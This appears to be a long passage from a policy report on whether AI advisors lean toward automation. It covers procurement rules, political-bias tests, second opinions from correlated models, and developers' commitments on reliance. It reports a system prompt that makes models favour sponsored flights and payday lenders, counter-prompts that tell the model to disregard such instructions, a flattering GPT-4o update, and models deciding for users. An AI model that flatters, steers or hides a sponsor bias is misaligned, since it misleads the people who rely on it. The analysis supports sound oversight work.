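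*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how to apply the order. New contracts must include both principles, and vendors must supply basic documents and a way for users to report violations. Agencies that want more assurance can ask for the vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) passed these requirements on to its buyers in May.

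The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, has drafted a standard contract clause. Under the March 2026 draft, contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles, and a contractor that failed could owe the cost of removing its system, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The June draft dropped the reference to efforts and required contractors to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, filed its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

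Enforcement looks weak. Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors evaluate themselves and that agencies have to revise existing contracts only where practicable. Users' complaints usually go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest in handling them. She adds that agencies kept expanding their use of xAI's Grok after a coalition including her organisation sent OMB examples of biased answers.

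Neither the order nor the guidance mentions advice about AI. An agency could argue that belief in inevitable automation is an ideological dogma, but the ban on encoding judgments covers only what developers do intentionally, not a bias that training produced by accident. The truth-seeking requirement is more useful here because it applies whatever the cause. A chatbot would violate it by telling a benefits agency that AI systems were more accurate than the evidence showed. OMB's requirements do not apply to national security systems, which is the larger gap for advice about racing, although OMB encourages agencies to follow them there where practicable.

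### How developers measure even-handedness

Developers have mostly adopted mirrored treatment. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. Each pair makes similar requests from opposing political perspectives, and a model grades whether the two answers are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Developers have since released newer models.

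The same results show that a model can be neutral in one sense but much less so in another. Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides alike in 94% of pairs but mentioned opposing views in only 35% of its answers. It could write equally good one-sided essays for opposing positions, which is fair across users but gives each user only one side of the argument.

Sonnet 4.5 also graded the answers, including its own. It agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. But two graders who agree can both be too lenient. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one was polite but never did what the user had asked.

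OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models on about 500 prompts, with five prompts per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative wording. It counts an answer as biased if it dismisses the user's view, inflames it, states political opinions as the model's own, covers only one side, or refuses without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than earlier models, and OpenAI estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias. That figure is low partly because few people ask ChatGPT about politics.

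A model's score on a political test may also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) gave six models standard political tests and changed only the asker's stated identity. It concluded from 30,990 responses that such tests partly measure how a model adapts to the asker's apparent identity. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's grading rules to other languages and found that a model's neutrality can change with the language of the prompt.

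Neither company describes testing advice on delegation or racing. Anthropic concentrated on current American politics, and OpenAI drew its topics from party platforms and cultural disputes. Anthropic does want Claude to present several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus", which could be read to include how much work to give AI. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's written rules for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), comes closer with an example in which a model should write a critique of OpenAI when a user requests one. But the insurer's managers need criticism of automation even if they don't think to ask for it.

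Both companies also let businesses that build on their models change the default. A consultancy could instruct its chatbot to argue for automation, and the managers might never know. A contract guaranteeing neutrality would therefore have to cover the finished product as well as the model behind it.

### Asking for a comparison table

Users can impose some balance themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) had twelve models act as assistants on a flight-booking site, with instructions that favoured sponsoring airlines. The options were a sponsored flight costing $1,200 to $1,500 and another on a comparable schedule costing $500 to $700. The researchers added short requests to the user's message and counted how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

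| Request added by the user | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions that favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a table was about thirty tokens long (some twenty words) and nearly eliminated the sponsored recommendations, though one small model, Granite 4.0 Micro, still made them 8% of the time. Rewriting the site's own instructions to put customers first lowered GPT-4o's rate only from 45% to 26%.

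The table probably explains only part of the result, because the same request included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone worked almost as well. The insurer has no such simple criterion. Its managers care about cost, accuracy, fairness to claimants and keeping people who can check the work, and the chatbot could bias a table by choosing which of these to include as columns.

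The remedy does not extend to harmful products either. When a user described financial distress and the instructions favoured payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, the two OpenAI models promoted them in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 95.8% of 1,000. The researchers counted these cases by keyword, so the totals occasionally include a warning against such loans. They did not test the table request in these trials, and they doubt that comparing prices would help somebody in distress. A neutral table of payday lenders could still lead the user to borrow from one. Similarly, a neutral table of AI agents would help the insurer choose a supplier but not decide whether to automate.

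### Choosing a baseline

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no position is neutral in itself. The midpoint between two sides is also a position, and taking no side favours whichever is stronger. For example, if managers ask a chatbot whether to replace their clerks with AI and it declines to advise, they may hear only from a software salesman. If it treats the present arrangement as neutral, the managers need a reason to adopt AI, but if it starts from what competitors are doing, they may need a reason to keep the clerks.

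They reply, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality can be a matter of degree. An auditor can also test for some biases without choosing a baseline. Suppose one firm uses clerks where AI would be three points more accurate, another uses AI where clerks would be three points more accurate, and switching costs the same in both. A chatbot that recommends switching only to AI applies a lower standard to AI, whichever arrangement one considers normal. In real cases, a good advisor might want a larger gain in accuracy before recommending automation, because experienced clerks are hard to replace once they have left.

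### The menu of options

Balanced advice can still mislead if the options are poorly chosen. If a chatbot advising managers describes three ways to automate and one way to keep the clerks, giving each option equal space devotes three-quarters of the answer to automation. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found that people tend to spread their choices evenly over whatever categories they see, so the way the options are grouped could itself influence the managers. Similarly, a ministry that asks whether to accelerate, match its rival or fall behind has left out the option of agreeing on a mutual limit with its rival, and the phrase "fall behind" makes restraint sound like a loss.

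A rule could require the chatbot to list certain options whenever they are feasible, such as a reversible trial for the insurer or a verified limit for the ministry. People who would bear the consequences could add other options, as George's custodian was supposed to bring in missing views. Listing an option does not ensure that the chatbot will consider it seriously, since the models in Payne's nuclear games ignored every concession on their list of options. Auditors would have to check both whether the chatbot lists the required options and how well it argues for them.

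### When the evidence is one-sided

Requiring balance can also deprive people of advice they need. If an AI system has failed nine trials out of ten, the managers want the chatbot to advise against it, and a rule forbidding this would not protect anyone. Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting opposing views as equals can mislead people about how credible each view is, and that covering every view can overwhelm them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* rejects "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view.

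This is a good argument against refusal and equal space, but it mostly doesn't apply to the strongest-case rule. The chatbot can deal with a weak option in two sentences, say that the evidence against it is overwhelming and recommend something else. The rule's weakness is that the chatbot can still favor one side in its recommendation. Pradhan and colleagues found that models which argued assigned sides with nearly equal force still steered users when giving advice. The managers could limit this influence by reading the competing cases and writing down their own provisional choice before they see the chatbot's recommendation. If the two differ, they can ask which evidence accounts for the difference and check it themselves.

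## Second opinions from other developers' models

The insurer's managers could also ask another developer's model the same question. This would take minutes and cost almost nothing, whereas a second medical or legal opinion can be slow and expensive. A second advisor helps if it makes different mistakes from the first and gains nothing from giving the same answer. Human advisors often meet both conditions, but models from rival developers may meet neither.

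### What averaging removes

Suppose several models estimate how much better an AI system would be than the clerks. If the true figure is *v*, model *i*'s estimate is

*aᵢ* = *v* + *L* + *dᵢ* + *eᵢ*.

Here *L* is the *shared lean*, the part of a lean that advisors from different developers have in common. The term *dᵢ* is the lean specific to one developer, such as a preference for its own agents, and it averages zero across developers. The term *eᵢ* is noise, which changes each time the managers ask.

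Asking the same model many times and averaging its answers removes only the noise. Averaging the answers of *n* developers' models also shrinks the developer-specific leans. If those leans and the noise are independent, the variance of the average is

(σ²_d + σ²_e) / *n*,

which falls towards zero as *n* grows. But the average still misses the truth by *L*, however many models the managers consult. Comparing two models doesn't reveal the shared lean either, because it cancels out:

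*a*₁ − *a*₂ = (*d*₁ − *d*₂) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂).

The salary estimates that Trabelsi and colleagues collected from eleven models show how much a shared bias can matter. Suppose that two jobs, one of them in AI, both pay $100,000. Based on the measured biases, the least affected model would estimate that the AI job pays about $4,600 more, and the most affected would estimate $18,900 more. Someone who asked both would see that they differ by $14,300 and know that at least one was wrong. But the average of the two would still overstate the AI job's relative pay by $11,750, and the average of all eleven would overstate it by $7,500. Choosing the smallest difference would be more accurate here, but the user would have no reason to do that unless they already suspected a bias toward AI jobs.

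A second opinion is good at exposing biases specific to one developer's models, such as the favouritism towards Anthropic that Betley and colleagues found in Claude. Measuring a bias that the models share requires a comparison from outside those models, such as known outcomes, an audit with matched cases, or advisors without the bias.

### Second opinions among people

In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) adapted the coin-jar experiment to test second opinions. He showed 743 people photographs of the jars online and gave them advice based on what the original advisors had said. The errors below are measured against what well-informed advisors without a conflict privately believed.

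| Advice received | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | $9.76 |
| One conflicted advisor, with the conflict disclosed | $6.49 |
| One unbiased advisor, with the incentive disclosed | $3.56 |
| One conflicted and one unbiased advisor, with nothing disclosed | $3.97 |
| A conflicted advisor, then an unbiased one, with both incentives disclosed | $2.75 |
| An unbiased advisor, then a conflicted one, with both incentives disclosed | $3.56 |

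When an advisor had disclosed a conflict of interest, adding an unbiased second opinion cut the average error by 58%. Disclosure had made matters worse for people with only a conflicted advisor, but it helped those who also had an unbiased one, because they could tell which one to believe. People also did better when the unbiased advice came last.

Participants were poor judges of how much help they needed. Those with no advisor were the most confident in their estimates and the least accurate, while those who did best were the least confident. The familiarity of coins may explain some of this. Robertson concluded that people can't be relied on to seek unbiased advice for themselves, which the participants who received it in his study didn't have to do, since they got it free and without asking.

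Robertson's advisors were simulated, so they could not react to the prospect of a second opinion. *Conflicted advice and second opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2015) used real advisors, who were again paid more if their clients overestimated the number of filled dots in a grid. Among advisors who did not know of any second advisor, 50.5% gave inflated advice, compared with 78.7% of those who knew that the client would also hear from an unbiased but less informed advisor. The advisors who knew about the second opinion also admitted to caring more about their own pay and less about helping. Clients were still better off with two advisors, as 48% estimated correctly, compared with 29% of those with one.

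In a second experiment, some clients could buy the extra opinion for $2. This option alone made the first advisors' advice worse. About 71% of these clients bought the opinion, and they were more than twice as likely to be right as those who didn't, but the price cancelled out what they gained. Clients who trusted the first advisor more were less likely to buy.

Fewer first advisors inflated their advice when the second advisor could expose them. The share was 45% when the second advisor knew the right answer and cost 50 cents, and 67% when she was expensive, poorly informed or both. With the cheap expert available, 80% of clients estimated correctly, compared with 9% when the second advisor was expensive and had seen the grid for ten seconds.

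Evidence from markets on the value of second opinions is mixed. In an experiment reported in *Second opinions in markets for expert services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016), experts both diagnosed a problem and sold the treatment, as many doctors do. Letting customers pay for a second opinion significantly reduced overtreatment. Lowering the price of second opinions led customers to seek more of them but did not reduce overtreatment further. *On the value of second opinions* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2020), a field experiment with computer repairers, found that showing the repairer another expert's opinion neither made repairs more successful nor lowered prices.

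Health insurers, including the American public programmes Medicare and Medicaid, have sometimes required a second opinion before a patient acts on a conflicted doctor's advice. Sah and Loewenstein cite medical studies in which second opinions improved breast cancer care and reduced unnecessary surgery. Second opinions can work partly because doctors disagree. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 28% recommended treatment. A patient who got this bad advice and then chose another of those dentists at random would have about a 72% chance of finding one who recommended no treatment.

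### How alike models are

Disagreements between models are less useful than those between the dentists, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for how likely a model was to give each answer.

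Several studies in 2026 expressed this similarity as a number of independent votes. If *n* advisors' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their combined verdict carries about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and found a correlation of 0.39. The nine were therefore worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The best single model did as well as the panel or better. Kohli gives human annotators between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on three such datasets, although the majority view of human annotators also defined the right answers.

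Kohli's panel included older models such as GPT-4o, but newer ones seem no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers to a prompt was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from rival companies, were each right more than 90% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

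Small open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download and run them, had much more independent errors. Their correlation with the leading models was only 0.07, but they were right just 66% of the time. To see which kind of second opinion is worth more, one can use a formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two advisors are wrong with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both are wrong is

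*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose a leading model gets 8 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. Given the accuracies and correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured, a second model would do roughly the following.

| Second model | Wrong answers it disputes (of 8) | Right answers it disputes (of 92) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, with independent errors | 7 | 7 |
| A rival developer's leading model | 3 | 3 |
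| A small open-weight model | 4 | 30 |

A rival's model would miss most of the mistakes, but its objections would be worth investigating because about half would be right. The small model would catch slightly more mistakes but would also raise 30 false alarms. These figures come from questions with agreed answers, and the models' errors could overlap more or less than this when they give advice about automation.

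Choosing a model from a different family may help less than it seems to. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using readings of the models' internal activity. With one method of reading this activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as the overlap in their errors.

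They also devised a test that needs no answer key. An auditor could ask two models separately whether the AI system would make fewer mistakes than the clerks, and whether the clerks would make fewer than the AI system. If both models say yes to both questions, they must have made the same mistake. But the test would miss a consistent bias toward automation, because both models would answer yes to the first question and no to the second, just as they would if the AI system really were better.

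### Do rival developers want the same answer?

Rival developers compete for the insurer's money, so each has a reason to point out faults in the other's agents. That makes a rival's model a promising second advisor on which agents to buy. But it is a poor advisor on whether to automate at all, because the developers' interests largely coincide on that question. None of them earns anything if the insurer keeps its clerks.

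A rival developer may gain even more from automation than the first developer does if it expects to win the contract. Their models can give the same answer without the companies colluding, since each company can train its own model on feedback that rewards enthusiasm for AI. Nobody appears to have tested whether models criticise rival developers' products while agreeing that the customer should buy some AI product.

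The same problem arises when a ministry asks whether to speed up its AI programme, because several developers might expect to supply the programme. In crises that don't involve AI, a second model may be more useful. The models Jensen and colleagues tested differed widely in how often they recommended nuclear options, so comparing models could at least identify an unusually hawkish one.

### Four kinds of second advisor

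The managers could look beyond a rival company's chatbot.

| Second advisor | What it could expose | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developer's model | Favouritism towards the first developer's products | The shared lean and the developers' common interest in selling AI |
| Open-weight model run by the principal | The same favouritism, without sending data to another developer | The shared lean, and many ordinary mistakes if the model is small |
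| Model trained to argue against delegation | Costs and risks that the first advisor left out | Whether those risks outweigh the benefits |
| Human panel | A lean that models share | The panel's own interests and prejudices |

An open-weight model suits a ministry that can't send secret plans to a company. The developer may earn nothing when the ministry runs the model. It also can't change the model without the ministry's knowledge, so an audit stays valid for longer. But open weights don't guarantee neutral advice. Seven of the eleven models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested had open weights, and all seven leaned toward AI in the salary test. If an audit showed that such a model favoured automation by the equivalent of five points of accuracy, managers could require the AI system to be at least five points more accurate before they followed the model's advice to automate.

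A model trained to argue against delegation is also biased, but in the opposite direction. Averaging its verdict with the first model's would give the right answer only if the two biases were equal in size, and anyone who had measured them could correct the first model directly. The managers would learn little from its verdict, because it would oppose automation whether or not automating was a good idea. Its arguments may still be useful. The managers could check whether they include a specific problem, such as claims in a language the AI handles badly, or only general worries. If the model found no specific problem, that would be modest evidence in favour of automating. This is an automated version of the devil's advocate, and nobody seems to have tested whether it improves decisions about delegation.

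A human panel is the best candidate for revealing a bias that the models share, because people don't learn their views the way models do. The insurer might ask three claims managers from other companies, including one who automated and one who tried it and went back to clerks. They would cost far more than a chatbot, and they could be biased too, since people often trust human experts more than algorithms. If the panel disagrees with every model, that doesn't prove the models are wrong, but it gives the insurer a reason to look for the evidence behind the disagreement. Panellists should write down their views before consulting any chatbot, because its answers could pass the same bias on to them.

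### Choosing the advisor and handling disagreement

The first developer shouldn't choose the second advisor, for the same reason that a company shouldn't choose its own inspector. The person who wants automation shouldn't choose it either. Suppose the clerks are in fact better, but each of five models has a 30% chance of recommending automation anyway. If their errors are independent, a manager who keeps asking until one says yes will succeed with probability

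1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83%.

If the five always made the same mistakes, he would succeed only 30% of the time. Independent advisors therefore help a principal who counts every answer, but they also give one who is shopping for approval more chances to get it. The insurer's board could prevent this by choosing the second advisor and the wording of the question before anyone sees an answer, and then recording every reply.

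The second advisor should answer before it sees the first opinion. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, the second advisors never saw the first advisor's recommendation, so their advice was independent. A model that sees another's answer may simply agree with it. Even if it doesn't defer, a model is poor at catching mistakes it would make itself. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they made the same error themselves. Once the second model has answered, the managers can show it the first answer and ask what would have to be true for that answer to be right.

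They should also not tell the first model at the start that there will be a second opinion, in case it becomes less careful, as the human advisors did when somebody else would also advise. An auditor could test for this effect by telling the model, in half of the test cases, that another advisor would review its answer. Developers may react differently from their models. If customers routinely compared a model's advice with that of a cheap and accurate reviewer, its developer would have a reason to correct any bias the reviewer could expose.

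When two models disagree, managers should ask each for the estimates behind its advice. Taking a vote or splitting the difference would ignore the information in the disagreement. Suppose one model expects the AI system to settle 95% of claims correctly and the other expects 88%. A trial on 500 past claims would measure the true rate to within about three percentage points, which is usually enough to tell which estimate was closer. If the models agree on the facts but one gives more weight to keeping experienced staff, a trial can't resolve the disagreement, and the board has to decide how much keeping those staff matters.

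A ministry in a crisis may not have time to investigate a disagreement between its AI advisors, so it could decide in advance to take whichever step is easier to reverse, such as raising readiness without announcing a deadline. Models that share a bias are most likely to agree where that bias is strongest. If a decision would be hard to undo, such as dismissing every experienced clerk or abandoning an agreement to limit AI development, the principal should therefore treat agreement between two models as little more than one model's opinion and consult people before acting.

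## Developers' commitments not to foster excessive reliance

Several developers have published documents on how their assistants should treat people who depend on them. If these promises worked, the insurer would need less outside protection, because the chatbot would discourage users from carelessly handing decisions over to it. Reliance is *excessive* if the user would not endorse it on reflection, or if it erodes the user's own judgment. A manager may be content to have a chatbot draft her letters for the rest of her career, but if she has let it choose her staff for so long that she can no longer tell a good clerk from a bad one, she has probably lost a skill she wanted to keep.

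### What the developers have written

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long description of the values and conduct the company wants. Anthropic had previously trained Claude on a simple list of principles and moved away from that approach with the new document, according to *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026). Under the constitution, Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement with it or their reliance on it. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, Claude should give different help to someone who just wants a working program than to someone who wants to learn to code.

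Two other passages bear on conflicted advice. In the first, Anthropic says it does not want its own interests to get special weight when Claude informs or advises people. In the second, it says it wants to avoid, for now, giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back. The second passage is about society's choices, and gives Claude little guidance on whether a firm should automate its claims department.

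OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a "formal framework for model behavior." Under the October 2025 version, models should support users' ties to other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. The Spec has no general test for how much work or judgment a person should hand over. But under its rules, a model must not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself, which is closer to the insurer's concern. Models doing long tasks must also stay within a scope agreed with the user.

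Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The company opened a six-week consultation on 14 September 2026 and planned a revised version towards the end of the year.

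*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) gives the fullest account of the draft. Under the draft, a model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and must not hide information from human auditors. Before working on its own, it needs an agreed stopping condition, and it may not continue past that condition without new permission. If it can finish a task only by seriously violating the code, it must fail the task. These clauses keep people in control of a model while it works, whereas Anthropic's test is whether a person is better off depending on one.

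Google and Meta publish rules on how customers may use their models, but neither appears to have publicly defined acceptable reliance. Google's prohibited-use policy does require human supervision of automated decisions that could harm people's rights in fields such as employment and insurance.

| Text | Reliance it accepts | Does it cover organisations? | Advice on delegating to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
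| Anthropic's constitution | Whatever the person would endorse on reflection | The reliance passage concerns individual users | General caution about irrevocable power, but no rule for advising a firm |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No general test, but discourages emotional reliance | The reliance passage concerns individual users | No specific rule, though a model may not pursue OpenAI's revenue |
| Microsoft's draft | Autonomous work up to an agreed stopping point | Yes, firms that deploy a model take responsibility for using it appropriately | Governs a model once it has the work |
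| Google's use policy | High-stakes automated decisions only with human supervision | Yes, it binds business customers too | None |

The passages on reliance mostly concern dependence on the assistant itself. A chatbot that persuaded the insurer to install another company's claims software would not have made anyone more dependent on the chatbot, so it could comply with these passages even if its advice heavily favored automation. The passages also contain no guidance on racing.

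Anthropic's test is hard to apply to an organisation because it is unclear whose reflection counts. Each manager at the insurer may be glad to have handed over her routine decisions, but the board may discover five years later that none of its staff can settle a difficult claim. The clerks, whom the managers didn't consult, might have objected at the start.

### From document to behaviour

Publishing a document does not change how a model behaves. Anthropic calls its constitution a crucial part of training but concedes that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". A developer has four main ways to put such a document into practice.

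A developer can write *training examples* that follow its commitment, such as a request from a stressed manager paired with a suitable answer. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, published in 2022, automates part of this work. A model criticises its own answer against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains on the rewritten version. The developer can also have *graders* score answers for how well they follow the commitment, and reward the best ones. After training, it can put reminders in the model's standing instructions, or *system prompt*. It can also test a new model before release and hold it back if the model encourages dependence.

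The grading stage is where commercial pressure is most likely to enter, because developers also want users to like the answers. Suppose an assistant's reward combines the user's approval, *A*, with a grader's score for following the text, *C*:

reward = (1 − *w*)*A* + *wC*,

where *w* is the weight on the text. A manager asks the assistant to make a decision for her. An answer that simply decides gets 0.9 for approval and 0.2 for compliance, while one that helps her to decide gets 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours the answer that decides whenever

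0.3(1 − *w*) > 0.7*w*, or *w* < 0.3.

The developer could sincerely include its promise in training, give it a quarter of the weight, and still produce an assistant that breaks it.

OpenAI had a similar failure in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become far too flattering. OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard evaluations looked good and users in early trials liked it.

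A developer's written commitment can also fail after training, because a business that builds on the model can instruct it to be more decisive than the developer intended. The commitment may also not cover every model in a product. Hennis points out that Microsoft's draft code applies only to its own MAI models, not to other companies' models that it hosts, so customers would have to ask which model a feature uses to know whether the code applies. Microsoft isn't yet using the code in training, so it doesn't currently affect any of these models.

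### Testing whether assistants support human judgment

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that support people's control over their own lives, including asking clarifying questions, encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate requests and scored their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000 and chose 500 varied ones from those, which made 3,000 tests across the six behaviours. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded each answer, starting from 10 points and deducting points for each fault on a list.

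The tests of important decisions come closest to the insurer's problem. In each, a user asks the model to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. In early trials the models consistently declined, so the researchers added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. Average scores varied widely between developers.

| Developer | Leaving important decisions to the user |
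|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% |
| Google | 42.5% |
| Meta | 30.3% |
| OpenAI | 26.1% |
| xAI | 17.8% |

A typical response included some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Scores could also differ greatly between models from the same developer, as with OpenAI's o3 (48.8%) and GPT-4.1 (3.5%).

The models' ranking hardly changed when Sturgeon and colleagues used three other models as graders, two of them from rival developers, which is evidence against o3 having favoured itself. They also had 468 people rate 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, compared with 0.32 for a typical rater's agreement with the others. The raters disagreed so much that it is hard to say what a correct score would be.

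Models that scored well on one behaviour did not necessarily score well on others. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest, at 25.1%, on respecting a user's unusual values. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on keeping social boundaries, which includes declining to act as someone's partner or financial adviser, while the later Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. A developer's newer model may therefore be worse than its older one on a behaviour that customers had come to expect.

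These results predate Anthropic's 2026 constitution and cover models that developers have since replaced. Each test used a single invented message, though dependence tends to build up over months. Sturgeon and colleagues rightly warn against treating the scores as targets. An assistant could get a perfect score on this test by never giving a recommendation, even though users who ask for advice usually want one.

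Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a method designed to protect privacy to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. It looked for *disempowerment potential*, such as Claude confirming a user's belief that others were persecuting him, passing firm moral judgment on someone it had never heard from, or writing an entire personal message that the user then seemed to send unchanged.

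Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Even at a rate of one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a week would have 50,000 severe cases weekly. Disempowerment potential became more common over time, though that could be partly because people brought more personal problems to Claude.

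Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, which shows the conflict in the reward formula occurring in real use. A developer that trained on those ratings without correcting for this preference would be teaching its model to act against the developer's commitment not to foster excessive reliance.

Other evaluations have focused on emotional dependence. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. In automated tests that OpenAI wrote, covering difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an updated GPT-5 met the company's own standard 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. Anthropic has published evaluations of how Claude handles conversations about suicide and how often it tells users what they want to hear. None of these evaluations measures whether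 a company becomes too dependent on an assistant or whether an assistant recommends delegating too much.

### A manager hands over hiring

Suppose the head of the claims department hires about thirty people a year and dislikes interviewing. She asks an assistant to read every application, choose whom to hire and send the offers, with nobody checking. The developers do not publish a model answer to this request, so the table gives the most natural reading of each text.

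| Text | Likely reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Offers to sort the applications and draft the offers, asks whether she wants to stay practised at judging candidates, and advises her to keep the final choice | She may not endorse losing that skill, and applicants could suffer from mistakes |
| OpenAI's Model Spec and usage policies | Offers to summarise and compare candidates, and asks who will review the choices | The October 2025 policies bar automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review |
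| Microsoft's draft | Checks the insurer's own policy, then works to an agreed stopping point and keeps a record that an auditor can read | The firm's rules outrank the manager's wishes, and the model needs fresh permission to go on |
| Google's use policy | Helps with the work but insists on human supervision | Employment counts as a high-risk field |

With any of the likely replies, the assistant would do most of the work. The replies differ mainly in what they leave for the manager to do, which in practice could be almost nothing. If she approves thirty names in ten minutes, the assistant has still done the hiring, even though a person reviewed the decisions. The assistant might also favour applicants who trust AI, as screening models did in the *LLM Nepotism* experiments.

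A better reply would help her keep using her own judgment. The assistant could suggest that she read a random fifth of the applications, or 80 of the 400 each year, and write down her verdicts before seeing its ranking. If she and the assistant often disagreed, she would know to look more closely at both her own standards and its choices. She could also still do the job if the insurer changed suppliers.

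If she asks whether she *should* hand over hiring, most of these rules don't apply, because they concern what an assistant does with work it already has. An assistant could warmly recommend the handover and then carry it out without breaking them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules against favouring their own commercial interests do apply to the recommendation, but they don't cover unintended bias.

### Who can enforce a promise

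If a developer's text is specific enough, anyone can send its chatbot the hiring request and compare the answer with the text. Microsoft's stopping conditions can be tested this way. "Endorse on reflection" is much harder to test because it depends on what a particular person would think later. Normally, only the developer can see how its assistant behaves in real conversations and how much weight the text received in training, unless it gives outside evaluators access.

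A customer usually cannot enforce such a document as a contract. ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Responsible AI Principles* makes this point about an older set of Microsoft commitments, but notes that the ban on deceptive practices in section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act could still apply. The FTC can use section 5 against statements likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. Customers cannot sue under section 5 themselves, although many states have similar laws.

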